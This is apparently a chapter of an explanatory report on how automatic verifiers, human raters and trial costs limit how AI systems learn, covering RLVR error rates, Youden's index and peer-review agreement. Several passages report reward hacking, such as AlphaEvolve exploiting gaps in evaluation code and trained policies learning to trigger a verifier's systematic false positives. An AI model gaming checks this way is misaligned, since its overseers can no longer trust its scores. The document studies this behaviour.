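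## Verifiability: automatic checks and the errors they make

Even when a learner has run enough trials to average out luck, how far it can trust the results depends on whether people agree on what counts as success and whether a test that takes few resources can detect it.

Mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Software is harder to check. People usually agree that a sorting program should sort every possible list, but unit tests run it on only a few lists, so a program can pass them all and still fail on others. Whether Wei's bison-and-broccoli diet makes people healthier is also an objective question, but no cheap test can answer it today. People usually disagree about what makes an essay good.

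Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). *Checking the Checkers*, their October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, cites an audit of five sets of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that nobody could prove and others that were trivially true.

Some problems can also be checked only with extra information. *Rethinking Verifiability* contrasts a coding task that includes its own tests with a competition math problem, where checking an answer without the key is almost as hard as finding it. A system can search directly for a solution nobody knows yet if the problem comes with a test. If checking requires an answer key, someone already has the solution, so the purpose of checking is to train a policy that can solve new problems.

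### AlphaEvolve: searching against an exact score

AlphaEvolve, Google's guess-and-check system, searches directly for programs that score well. The user provides a problem description and an evaluation function, which is code that scores any proposed solution. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, the evaluation function scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for the next generation. The original paper, *AlphaEvolve*, limits the system to problems with automatic scoring and excludes those that need manual experiments.

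Scoring a candidate usually takes far less computation than calling a language model. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) therefore had the model write programs that search for solutions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the model could start a search through millions of candidates.

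On a set of 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for most and improved on it for several, usually after no more than a few hours of preparation. On one fairly simple problem, a run with a cheap model cost a few dollars and beat the best published bound.

In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between the cylinders led to a faster and more successful search than the obvious score, which is the number that touch. That count gives no credit for a near miss.

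An exact score can measure the wrong thing. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluation code checks only a finite set of points. A search may then find a function that dips below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps of this kind. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that some of AlphaEvolve's programs raised their scores without making real progress, even though AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) concludes that correctness is inseparable from how the user specifies the score.

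Searching for examples also can't show that no better example exists. A packing of 11 hexagons shows that a certain outer hexagon is big enough to hold them, but not that every smaller one is too small. That takes a proof, which other systems can sometimes provide. In one case AlphaEvolve found a family of constructions, a second AI system proved a formula for their size, and a third translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of AI agents with formal verification to improve algorithms for modeling fusion energy and chemistry.

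### How random errors shrink the signal

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model using automatic checks. A program compares each of the model's attempts with an answer key or runs tests on it, then assigns a reward of 1 or 0. A method such as GRPO uses these rewards to update the model.

The verifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its *false-positive rate*, FP, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Its *false-negative rate*, FN, is the share of right answers it rejects. If a policy is right with probability p, the share of its answers that pass is

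p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN)p.

The first FP on the right is the same for every policy, so it cancels when a learner compares two of them. The true difference between the policies shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − FP − FN,

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a J of 0.

Suppose a verifier accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of right ones, so J = 0.5. Policies with true success rates of 50% and 52% then appear to succeed 50% and 51% of the time. The variance hardly changes, so by the sample-size formula, telling them apart takes about 40,000 trials per policy instead of 10,000. Near a 50% success rate, random errors multiply the number of trials needed by about 1/J².

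When successes are rare, false positives do much more damage than false negatives. With an exact check, distinguishing a policy that succeeds 1% of the time from one that succeeds 2% of the time takes about 2,400 trials per policy. If the check rejects 5% of right answers, this rises only to about 2,500, but if it accepts 5% of wrong answers, it rises to about 10,700. J is 0.95 in both cases. At that false-positive rate, about five in six of the 1% policy's passing answers are wrong.

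Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to training with GRPO. In their simplest model, the success rate p on a question changes at the rate

dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the model eventually learns to answer correctly. If J is 0, it drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. With the verifier from the example above, learning is half as fast as with an exact one when p is 50%, and about a third as fast when p is 10%. Rising from 10% to 90% takes about 2.4 times as long.

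Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", but real training runs are finite. In their coding experiments with J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when rewards were correct. Many trainers also penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior, and with that penalty even unlimited training may not close the gap.

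### How often verifiers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collect measured error rates, from which it is easy to calculate J:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of math problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score math answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
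| Weak AI judge applying medical grading criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |

The verifier with J = 0.5 in the calculation above was therefore a realistic example.

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example because the key lists 1/2 and the model wrote 0.5. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Small details of setup can greatly change how many correct answers a checker accepts. Four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key.

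Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, by accepting incorrect programs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong. In a sample of real software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks. Having a language model write the tests doesn't necessarily help. In one audit, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

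Language models used as verifiers usually accept too many wrong answers, though AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they make similar mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

Nearly all of these rates were measured on fixed collections of answers, but a policy's answers change during training. One verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A verifier may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves and moves on to harder problems.

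### Learning with 40% of the rewards flipped

Even very inaccurate rewards can produce large gains. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 57,000 math problems and flipped the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to them earned a point and right answers earned nothing. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for correct rewards.

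On average, 60% of questions push the model in the right direction and 40% in the wrong one, so a fifth of the signal remains (J = 0.2). With an even split, the two cancel out and J is 0, and the model failed to learn in that case.

But J can't be the whole explanation, because a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of questions had flipped rewards, even though J was 0.4. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the Qwen model just for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the model kept reasoning until it ran out of space. They conclude that the model had learned to reason during pretraining and that the rewards mostly brought out that ability.

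Another possibility is that the model had already seen some of the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, a closely related Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama did so for 3.8%. Random rewards raised that Qwen model's accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still dispute the cause, but a gain from random rewards cannot come from information in the rewards. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the 40% result is weak evidence about what other models can tolerate.

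### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

Gupta and Joshi's main finding is that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. They distinguish random from systematic errors, following *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). An error is *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on something else about the question or answer. A policy may learn to cause systematic errors, but it cannot learn to cause random ones.

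Suppose a verifier accepts any answer with a certain irrelevant feature, and 5% of a model's answers have it. The false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95, which looks excellent. But if the model is right 20% of the time, an answer without the feature earns 0.2 points on average, while an answer with it always earns 1. Training therefore makes the feature more common until nearly every answer has it, and the false-positive rate is then close to 100% and J is close to 0.

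If answers with the feature are about as good as the rest, the model's real ability stops improving, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group passes. If the feature tends to come with worse reasoning, training makes that reasoning more common too, and performance can collapse.

Egashira and colleagues added errors to an exact verifier for decimal arithmetic. With correct rewards, one model reached 85.6% accuracy. One kind of exploitable false positive held accuracy at 64.3%, and another reduced it to 0.6%. The outcome depended largely on how common the rewarded behavior was at the start and whether it tended to occur with right or wrong answers. A rare behavior that occurred with wrong answers usually disappeared before it did any harm.

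Systematic false negatives were much less dangerous. In an extreme test, the verifier at first rejected nearly every right answer because of an irrelevant feature. The models learned to avoid the rejections and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A model that learns to avoid false negatives must still answer correctly to be rewarded, whereas false positives reward wrong answers.

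The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one comparison, removing half of the answers that a verifier wrongly accepted made the result worse, because the full set had pushed the model equally in opposite directions and the remaining half all pushed it the same way.

Occasional exact checks can reduce the harm done by a faulty verifier. When an exact verifier replaced the faulty one in every tenth update, most of the runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required an exact check in every second update. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded feature but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and provided no learning signal, so nearly all of the learning came from the exact checks.

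A policy cannot always learn to exploit a checker's systematic errors. In one study, weak unit tests raised a model's training reward by about 8 points without changing its accuracy on new problems, and the false positives did not grow over 800 updates.

### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) seem to reach a more reassuring conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others. Each time a problem came up in training, they randomly decided whether to reverse the test results for the whole group of attempts at it. The average score was 0.890 out of 1 with no results reversed. It fell by less than a point (0.01) with up to 20% of groups reversed, by about two points at 30%, and substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is considerable, since the 95%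 interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and they do not claim a general threshold.

Their explanation is that reversing a whole group turns every GRPO score A into −A. If this happens with probability q, the average score is

(1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A,

which still points in the right direction as long as q is below one half. The false-positive and false-negative rates both equal q, so 1 − 2q is simply J.

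Reversing individual attempts did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for correct results, though only two runs tested the individual reversals. This contradicts Lv and colleagues, who expected individual flips to be nearly harmless. GRPO's group comparison may explain it. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, reversing the whole group makes them all pass, and the update is still zero. Reversing attempts individually at 10% gives at least one of them a false pass 57% of the time, and GRPO then reinforces that wrong answer over the other seven. (Lv and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare attempts in this way.)

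The title also applies less well to the real AI judges that Plesner and colleagues tried. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the second looks much more like an exploitable error than random noise.

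The results are therefore compatible with those of Egashira and colleagues. A model can tolerate many random mistakes that change each time, because they partly cancel out. Mistakes it can learn to cause become more common as it learns. Errors that stay the same but that the model cannot exploit fall in between. Gupta and Joshi discuss a study by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong ones. This lowered average accuracy on five sets of math problems by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

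Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a rough guide to how well a verifier will train a model. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But another verifier, which was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, raised the trained model's performance by only 0.8 points.

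## Subjective judgment: when raters disagree

A verifier's error rate is meaningful only when answers can be right or wrong. Essays have no answer key, so researchers who ask people to score them usually report how often the raters agree.

Whether that figure is a ceiling on AI depends on why the experts disagree. A ceiling would mean that if two experts agree 75% of the time, a model trained and tested on their ratings could never do better than 75%.

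### Percentages, kappa and correlation

*Percentage agreement* is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high just because one verdict is common. For *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers labeled 200 agent tool calls. One reviewer marked 197 as correct and the other 192, and they agreed on 95.5%. If they had assigned the same numbers of "correct" labels at random, they would have agreed on about 94.6%.

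*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so raters who agree 75% of the time have a kappa of 0.5. For the tool calls, kappa is only 0.17.

For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation instead. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how errors of measurement weaken one. If two qualities truly have a correlation of ρ, their measured correlation is

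r = ρ√(R₁R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the *reliabilities* of the two measurements. A reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. A perfect predictor has ρ = 1 and no errors of its own, so its correlation with the ratings is √R, where R is their reliability. If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a perfect predictor reaches 0.71. It can agree with the raters better than they agree with each other, because a comparison between two raters contains both people's errors.

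### When disagreement is a ceiling

Suppose one essay in each pair really is better, and each rater picks it with probability p. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake on a pair says nothing about whether the other will make it too. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 75% of the time,

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75,

which gives p ≈ 0.85. A perfect judge would therefore match one rater 85% of the time. That is the real limit on measured agreement in this case, and it is a limit on the measurement, not on how good the judge can be.

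Random errors also average out. A majority of three such raters is right 94% of the time, and a majority of five is right 97.5% of the time. A model trained on many ratings can learn what the raters have in common without copying their individual errors, and become more accurate than any of them. If it were as accurate as the majority of five, it would agree with a single rater about 84% of the time, compared with 75% between two raters.

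Raters can also disagree because of lasting differences in taste. Suppose readers all agree on half of the pairs and split evenly on the other half, and each reader is sure of their own preference. Two readers chosen at random again agree 75% of the time, though nobody has made a mistake. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't match readers' preferences more than 75% of the time on average, however many ratings it is trained on. With full information about each reader's taste, a model could reach 100%.

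Showing raters the same pairs again, after they have forgotten their answers, can distinguish random error from differences in taste. Raters whose errors are random will contradict themselves about 25% of the time, while raters who differ in taste will give the same answers again.

A shared bias is harder to detect. Suppose the worse essay is longer in 10% of pairs, and its length leads each rater to choose it 85% of the time. Two raters still agree on about 75% of pairs, so their agreement rate doesn't reveal the bias. One rater is right in 78% of all pairs and a majority of five in 88%, but adding more raters can't raise accuracy above 90%. On the misleading pairs, adding raters lowers accuracy, from 15% for one rater to about 3% for a majority of five. A model trained on these ratings may learn to write longer essays, much as it would exploit a systematic error in an automatic checker.

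### Physicians and other professionals

Companies train chatbots partly on *preference data*, in which people choose between two answers to the same request. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which AI judges agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. If errors are independent, 80% agreement means each person is right about 89% of the time. An AI judge that matches people 80% of the time would then be about as accurate as one person and could still improve.

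HealthBench tests AI answers to health questions. Physicians decided whether each answer met a written criterion, and Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were positive, random verdicts in the same proportions would have differed about 35% of the time, so kappa is a little under 0.4. (On a different measure, the benchmark's developers found agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and AI graders.)

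Differences in strictness between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the ceiling on agreement is "largely structural". That seems too strong, because a typical case had only two graders and the analysis does not separate a physician's one-off mistakes from considered opinions about a case. If much of the disagreement comes from such mistakes, more graders per case would remove it.

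Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals to compare AI work with human work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's verdict H was 1 if the AI's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's was better, and the agreement between two graders was the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

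When one grader calls a tie and another picks a winner, the pair counts as half an agreement. By this measure, experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would score about 56%, so the experts' 70.8% is less impressive than it sounds.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, because experts could easily tell their work from a professional's. As models improve, that distinction gets harder to make and experts should disagree more, so a fall in agreement can be a sign of progress.

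Agreement also depends heavily on how the question is worded. *MKA* (2026) also applied the GDPval measure to professional tasks, but had people judge separate pass-or-fail criteria, and they agreed 99.8% of the time. Two accountants can agree that a report includes a cash-flow forecast and still disagree about which of two reports is better. Detailed criteria make scoring much more reliable, but whoever writes them has already made many of the subjective choices.

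### Conference papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.34.

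One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Greater selectivity would not have helped, since in 2021 the committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation and only three were on both lists. The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59, so by Spearman's formula a perfect predictor of the quality both were trying to measure could reach a correlation of 0.77 with either committee's average scores.

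Averaging several reviewers' scores seems to have helped less than it should. Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 score into a part shared by all reviewers of the paper, a part for the reviewer's general leniency and a part for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. With leniency removed, the shared and individual parts varied about equally, so two reviewers' scores should have a correlation of about 0.5. The averages of two groups of three independent reviewers should then have a correlation of about 0.75, but the correlation between the two committees' averages was only 0.55. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, so some of their apparently shared judgment was specific to that committee. Averaging five raters who have talked to each other may give a much less reliable score than averaging five who haven't.

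### Research proposals

In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton released *TASTE*, a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, with four researchers per proposal. When asked individually, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Afterward, their overall agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. When a researcher was strongly confident, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but these samples are too small to rule out chance. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. This figure applies only to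 clear cases, which are a minority of comparisons between proposals.

The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5's score fell to 48% when it was set to reason less before answering. Human disagreement can't explain scores this low, since other researchers matched the labels 77% of the time, and a perfect judge would reach about 87% if errors were independent. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

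Recordings of the discussions give a rare breakdown of why experts disagree. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time or more raters would reduce such errors. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal, and a commenter on the online post about *TASTE* doubted that this kind of setup allowed a considered opinion. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and experiments could settle these. But 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, and more evidence about the proposals would not resolve those.

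A low score could also mean that a model's judgment is good but different. Testing that requires some measure other than agreement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with the work researchers published in 2026. The models found many of the same topics and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI thought the AI proposals were less likely to succeed than the published work, and rated the ones with no human counterpart lowest.

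Human judgments do not always predict later results either. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later for papers accepted in 2014, but they did find one for rejected papers, so reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result is a reminder that two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that chose papers by the number of references would be consistent but not correct.

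### Writing

Writing gets fast, cheap feedback, but expert and lay readers may want different things, and no agreed test can show which group is right.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and human writers imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers came from leading US creative-writing programs and had or were pursuing a master of fine arts (MFA). Readers, including 28 with MFA training and 516 college-educated general readers, compared one human and one AI passage at a time without knowing which was which. In the first condition, the models, such as GPT-4o, received only instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers also trained ChatGPT on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

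| AI model | Readers | Chose the AI text for style | Chose the AI text for quality | Kappa for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples only | MFA-trained | 29% | 27% | 0.41 |
| Instructions and examples only | General | 51% | 57% | 0.08 |
| Trained on the author's works | MFA-trained | 74% | 58% | 0.67 |
| Trained on the author's works | General | 80% | 70% | 0.12 |

(The percentages in the first two rows follow from the study's odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI text 27% of the time, not 12%.)

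When the AI was given only instructions, general readers slightly preferred its writing (57%), while MFA-trained readers clearly preferred the human's (27% for the AI). Recruiting another 5,000 general readers would have made the 57% estimate more precise but would not have moved it closer to the experts' 27%. A company that trained a model on the general readers' choices would have rewarded prose that the experts disliked.

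General readers also hardly agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.08. Many of them could have chosen carelessly, or they could have had very different tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement because tastes vary, but kappa alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The experts agreed much more. After the extra training, they chose the AI text only 58% of the time, but they mostly agreed on which passage in each pair was better (kappa = 0.67). Trained readers therefore seem to share a standard, although they may also have learned similar prejudices from similar courses.

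The extra training used books that critics and prize juries already admired, rather than anyone's ratings, and both groups of readers came to prefer the model's passages. A model can therefore improve at a subjective task by imitation, without anyone first deciding whose scores to trust. The training also removed some habits that experts disliked. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone and 3% of those written after training. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of the experts' dislike of detectable AI writing. The passages were short, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model could hold a reader's interest for a whole novel.

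### Pooling ratings or modeling people

The usual way to train on preferences is to pool them. Each answer gets a single score s, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If 60% of raters choose A over B, A's score is about 0.4 higher. The scores are the same whether every rater was a little unsure or 60% firmly wanted A and 40% firmly wanted B. A policy that maximizes the score gives A to everyone. That is sensible if the raters were unsure, but if their tastes differ, 40% of them get the option they didn't want every time.

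Modeling each person separately avoids this but needs far more data per person. Suppose 90% of readers like plain prose, 10% like ornate prose, and any one rating reflects a reader's real taste 75% of the time. Pooling everyone's ratings gives all readers plain prose, which suits 90% of them. Giving each reader the style they chose in most of their own five ratings also suits about 90%, because some readers who like plain prose get ornate prose by mistake. Combining the two methods works better. If everyone starts with plain prose and a reader switches only after choosing ornate prose at least four times out of five, about 95% of readers get the style they like.

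When readers' tastes are evenly split, the average rating is useless for predicting what one reader will like, and that reader's own ratings are much more useful. Pooling ratings across readers is still often the best option when each person has given only one.

Modeling groups is a compromise that works only if people within a group agree. The MFA-trained readers in the writing study had similar enough taste for a model of it to be useful. Knowing that someone is a college-educated general reader is almost no help in predicting which passage they will prefer. For HealthBench, adjusting for each physician's strictness would change little, because strictness explains little of the variation. A useful model of individual physicians would have to learn which kinds of cases they judge differently, which takes many ratings from each physician.

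Pooling judgments can also make the same people lose every time. For this reason, Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove all subjectivity from peer review. They argue that some mistakes are unavoidable, so varied judgments may be better than uniform ones, because if one committee dislikes an unusual kind of paper, another may still accept it.

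## Cost: checkable results that are expensive to obtain

A rocket-engine test gives a quick and undisputed result, but how much engineers learn depends on how many firings they can pay for. With a budget of B, a fixed cost of F and a cost per trial of c, the number of trials is

n = (B − F)/c.

Suppose engineers have a budget of $10 million. The test stand costs $4 million and each firing costs $200,000, so they can afford 30 firings. Suppose also that one design in a hundred is excellent, that a single firing identifies an excellent design without error, and that the engineers can't tell in advance which designs are promising. They then have a 26% chance of finding an excellent one. Halving the price of the stand would allow 40 firings and raise the chance to 33%. Halving the price of a firing instead would allow 60 firings and raise it to 45%.

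With a budget of $5 million, the fixed cost matters more. The engineers can afford five firings. Halving the price of each firing would allow ten, and halving the price of the stand would allow 15. Noise also raises the cost of comparing two designs, because the sample-size formula requires about 32σ²/Δ² trials in total and the engineers pay c for each one.

### When failed trials do harm

Some harm is just another expense. If 2% of firings destroy a $5 million engine, that adds $100,000 to the average cost of a firing, and the engineers can budget for it.

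Injuries are different, because money can compensate a victim but can't undo the injury, and the people at risk are often not the ones who benefit. Regulators and ethics boards therefore tend to limit harm instead of putting a price on it. If each trial has a one in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring someone, and a regulator accepts at most a 1% chance of any injury across the program, the researchers can run ten trials, whatever their budget. More money allows more trials only if it makes each one safer. Cutting the risk to one in 100,000, for example, would allow about 1,000 trials. But some risks are part of what the trial has to measure. Researchers can test a drug on cells and animals first, but eventually they have to give it to people to learn whether it harms people.

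Irreversible trials are worse still, because the learner may not get to use what it learns. Suppose one option earns a point per decision and another ends the program for good, but the learner can't tell which is which. A third option safely earns 0.6 points per decision. Gambling on one of the first two earns 0.5 on average, so a sensible learner takes the safe option forever and never finds out which of the others was good. Over 10,000 decisions its regret is 4,000 points, compared with about 100 for a bandit learner that can recover from its mistakes. A country that releases a foreign insect to control a pest is in a similar position, since it can't recall the insects and start again.

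### Bayesian optimization

If trials are expensive, it is worth doing a lot of calculation to choose the next one. *Bayesian optimization* fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to choose the most promising or informative trial, runs that trial, updates the model and repeats.

For example, engineers adjusting a valve might expect any setting to score about 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. They try setting 50, which scores 8. Similar settings probably perform similarly. If the results at setting 50 and an untested setting have a correlation of ρ, the prediction for the untested setting becomes 6 + 2ρ, with a standard deviation of 2√(1 − ρ²).

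A common rule is to choose the trial with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. If the best result is f and the prediction for a new setting is μ with a standard deviation of s, this is

EI = (μ − f)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (μ − f)/s,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability.

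| Setting | Correlation with setting 50 | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.99 | 7.98 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 55 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| 65 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 1.99 | 0.20 |

Setting 51 has the highest predicted score, but it will almost certainly score about 8 again. The score at setting 65 is very uncertain and unlikely to beat 8. The engineers should try 55, which has the largest expected improvement. If trials differ in price, they can divide the expected improvement by the cost, so 65 would come first if a trial at 55 cost four times as much as one at 65.

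The method depends on the accuracy of its model. If the engine behaves very differently just above setting 50, the assumed correlation of 0.8 is wrong and the first few trials may be wasted.

### Successive halving and cheap tests

*Successive halving* starts with many candidates, tests each one a little, drops the worse half and doubles the testing of each remaining one. Suppose a laboratory has 16 materials, each test costs $10,000 and the budget is $640,000. The true strength of one material is 1 point higher than that of the others, which are all equal. Test scores have a standard deviation of 1 point.

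| Round | Materials | Tests of each | Cost | Chance that the best material survives the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | $160,000 | 83% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | $160,000 | 90% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | $160,000 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | $160,000 | 98% |

If the laboratory judges the materials in each round only by that round's results, it finds the best one about 70% of the time. If it instead spends the same money testing all 16 materials four times each, it finds the best one about 59% of the time. It would have to spend about a third more to reach 70% that way.

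The early rounds can also use a cheaper kind of test, known as a low-fidelity trial, such as a small sample, a short training run or a simulation. These tests can be useful even if they are fairly inaccurate. With $1 million, a laboratory could run ten exact tests at $100,000 each. If quality is normally distributed, the best of ten random candidates is about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The laboratory could instead run 500 cheap tests at $1,000 each and give the top five candidates the exact test. If the cheap scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the winner is about 2.3 standard deviations above average. At a correlation of about 0.15, the two approaches do equally well.

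But the short test can favor the wrong candidates. Successive halving is particularly bad at finding candidates that improve late, such as a training method that starts slowly and ends up ahead, because it drops them before they get a long test.

### Small training runs as a guide to large ones

Developers of large AI models use small training runs as their cheap tests. A *scaling law* describes how a model's prediction error L falls as the computation used in training, C, increases. A common form is

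L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−b),

where L₀ is the error that no amount of computation removes, and small runs provide estimates of L₀, a and b. The table shows the error above L₀ for two imaginary training recipes.

| Computation | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.619 |
| 10,000 | 0.410 | 0.348 |

A developer who ran only the two smallest sizes and chose the recipe with the lower error would pick A. Extrapolating the trends would favor B, because each tenfold increase in computation cuts B's excess error by 25% and A's by 20%. The four small runs use 22 units of computation in total, whereas running both recipes at full size would use 20,000.

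Extrapolation handles a reversal like this one because the trend is visible in the small runs. It fails if a technique has no effect below a certain size, or if the trend changes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that the most important innovations in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for a large Llama model. A company that tested those innovations only on tiny models might have rejected some of them.

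### Does computation limit AI research?

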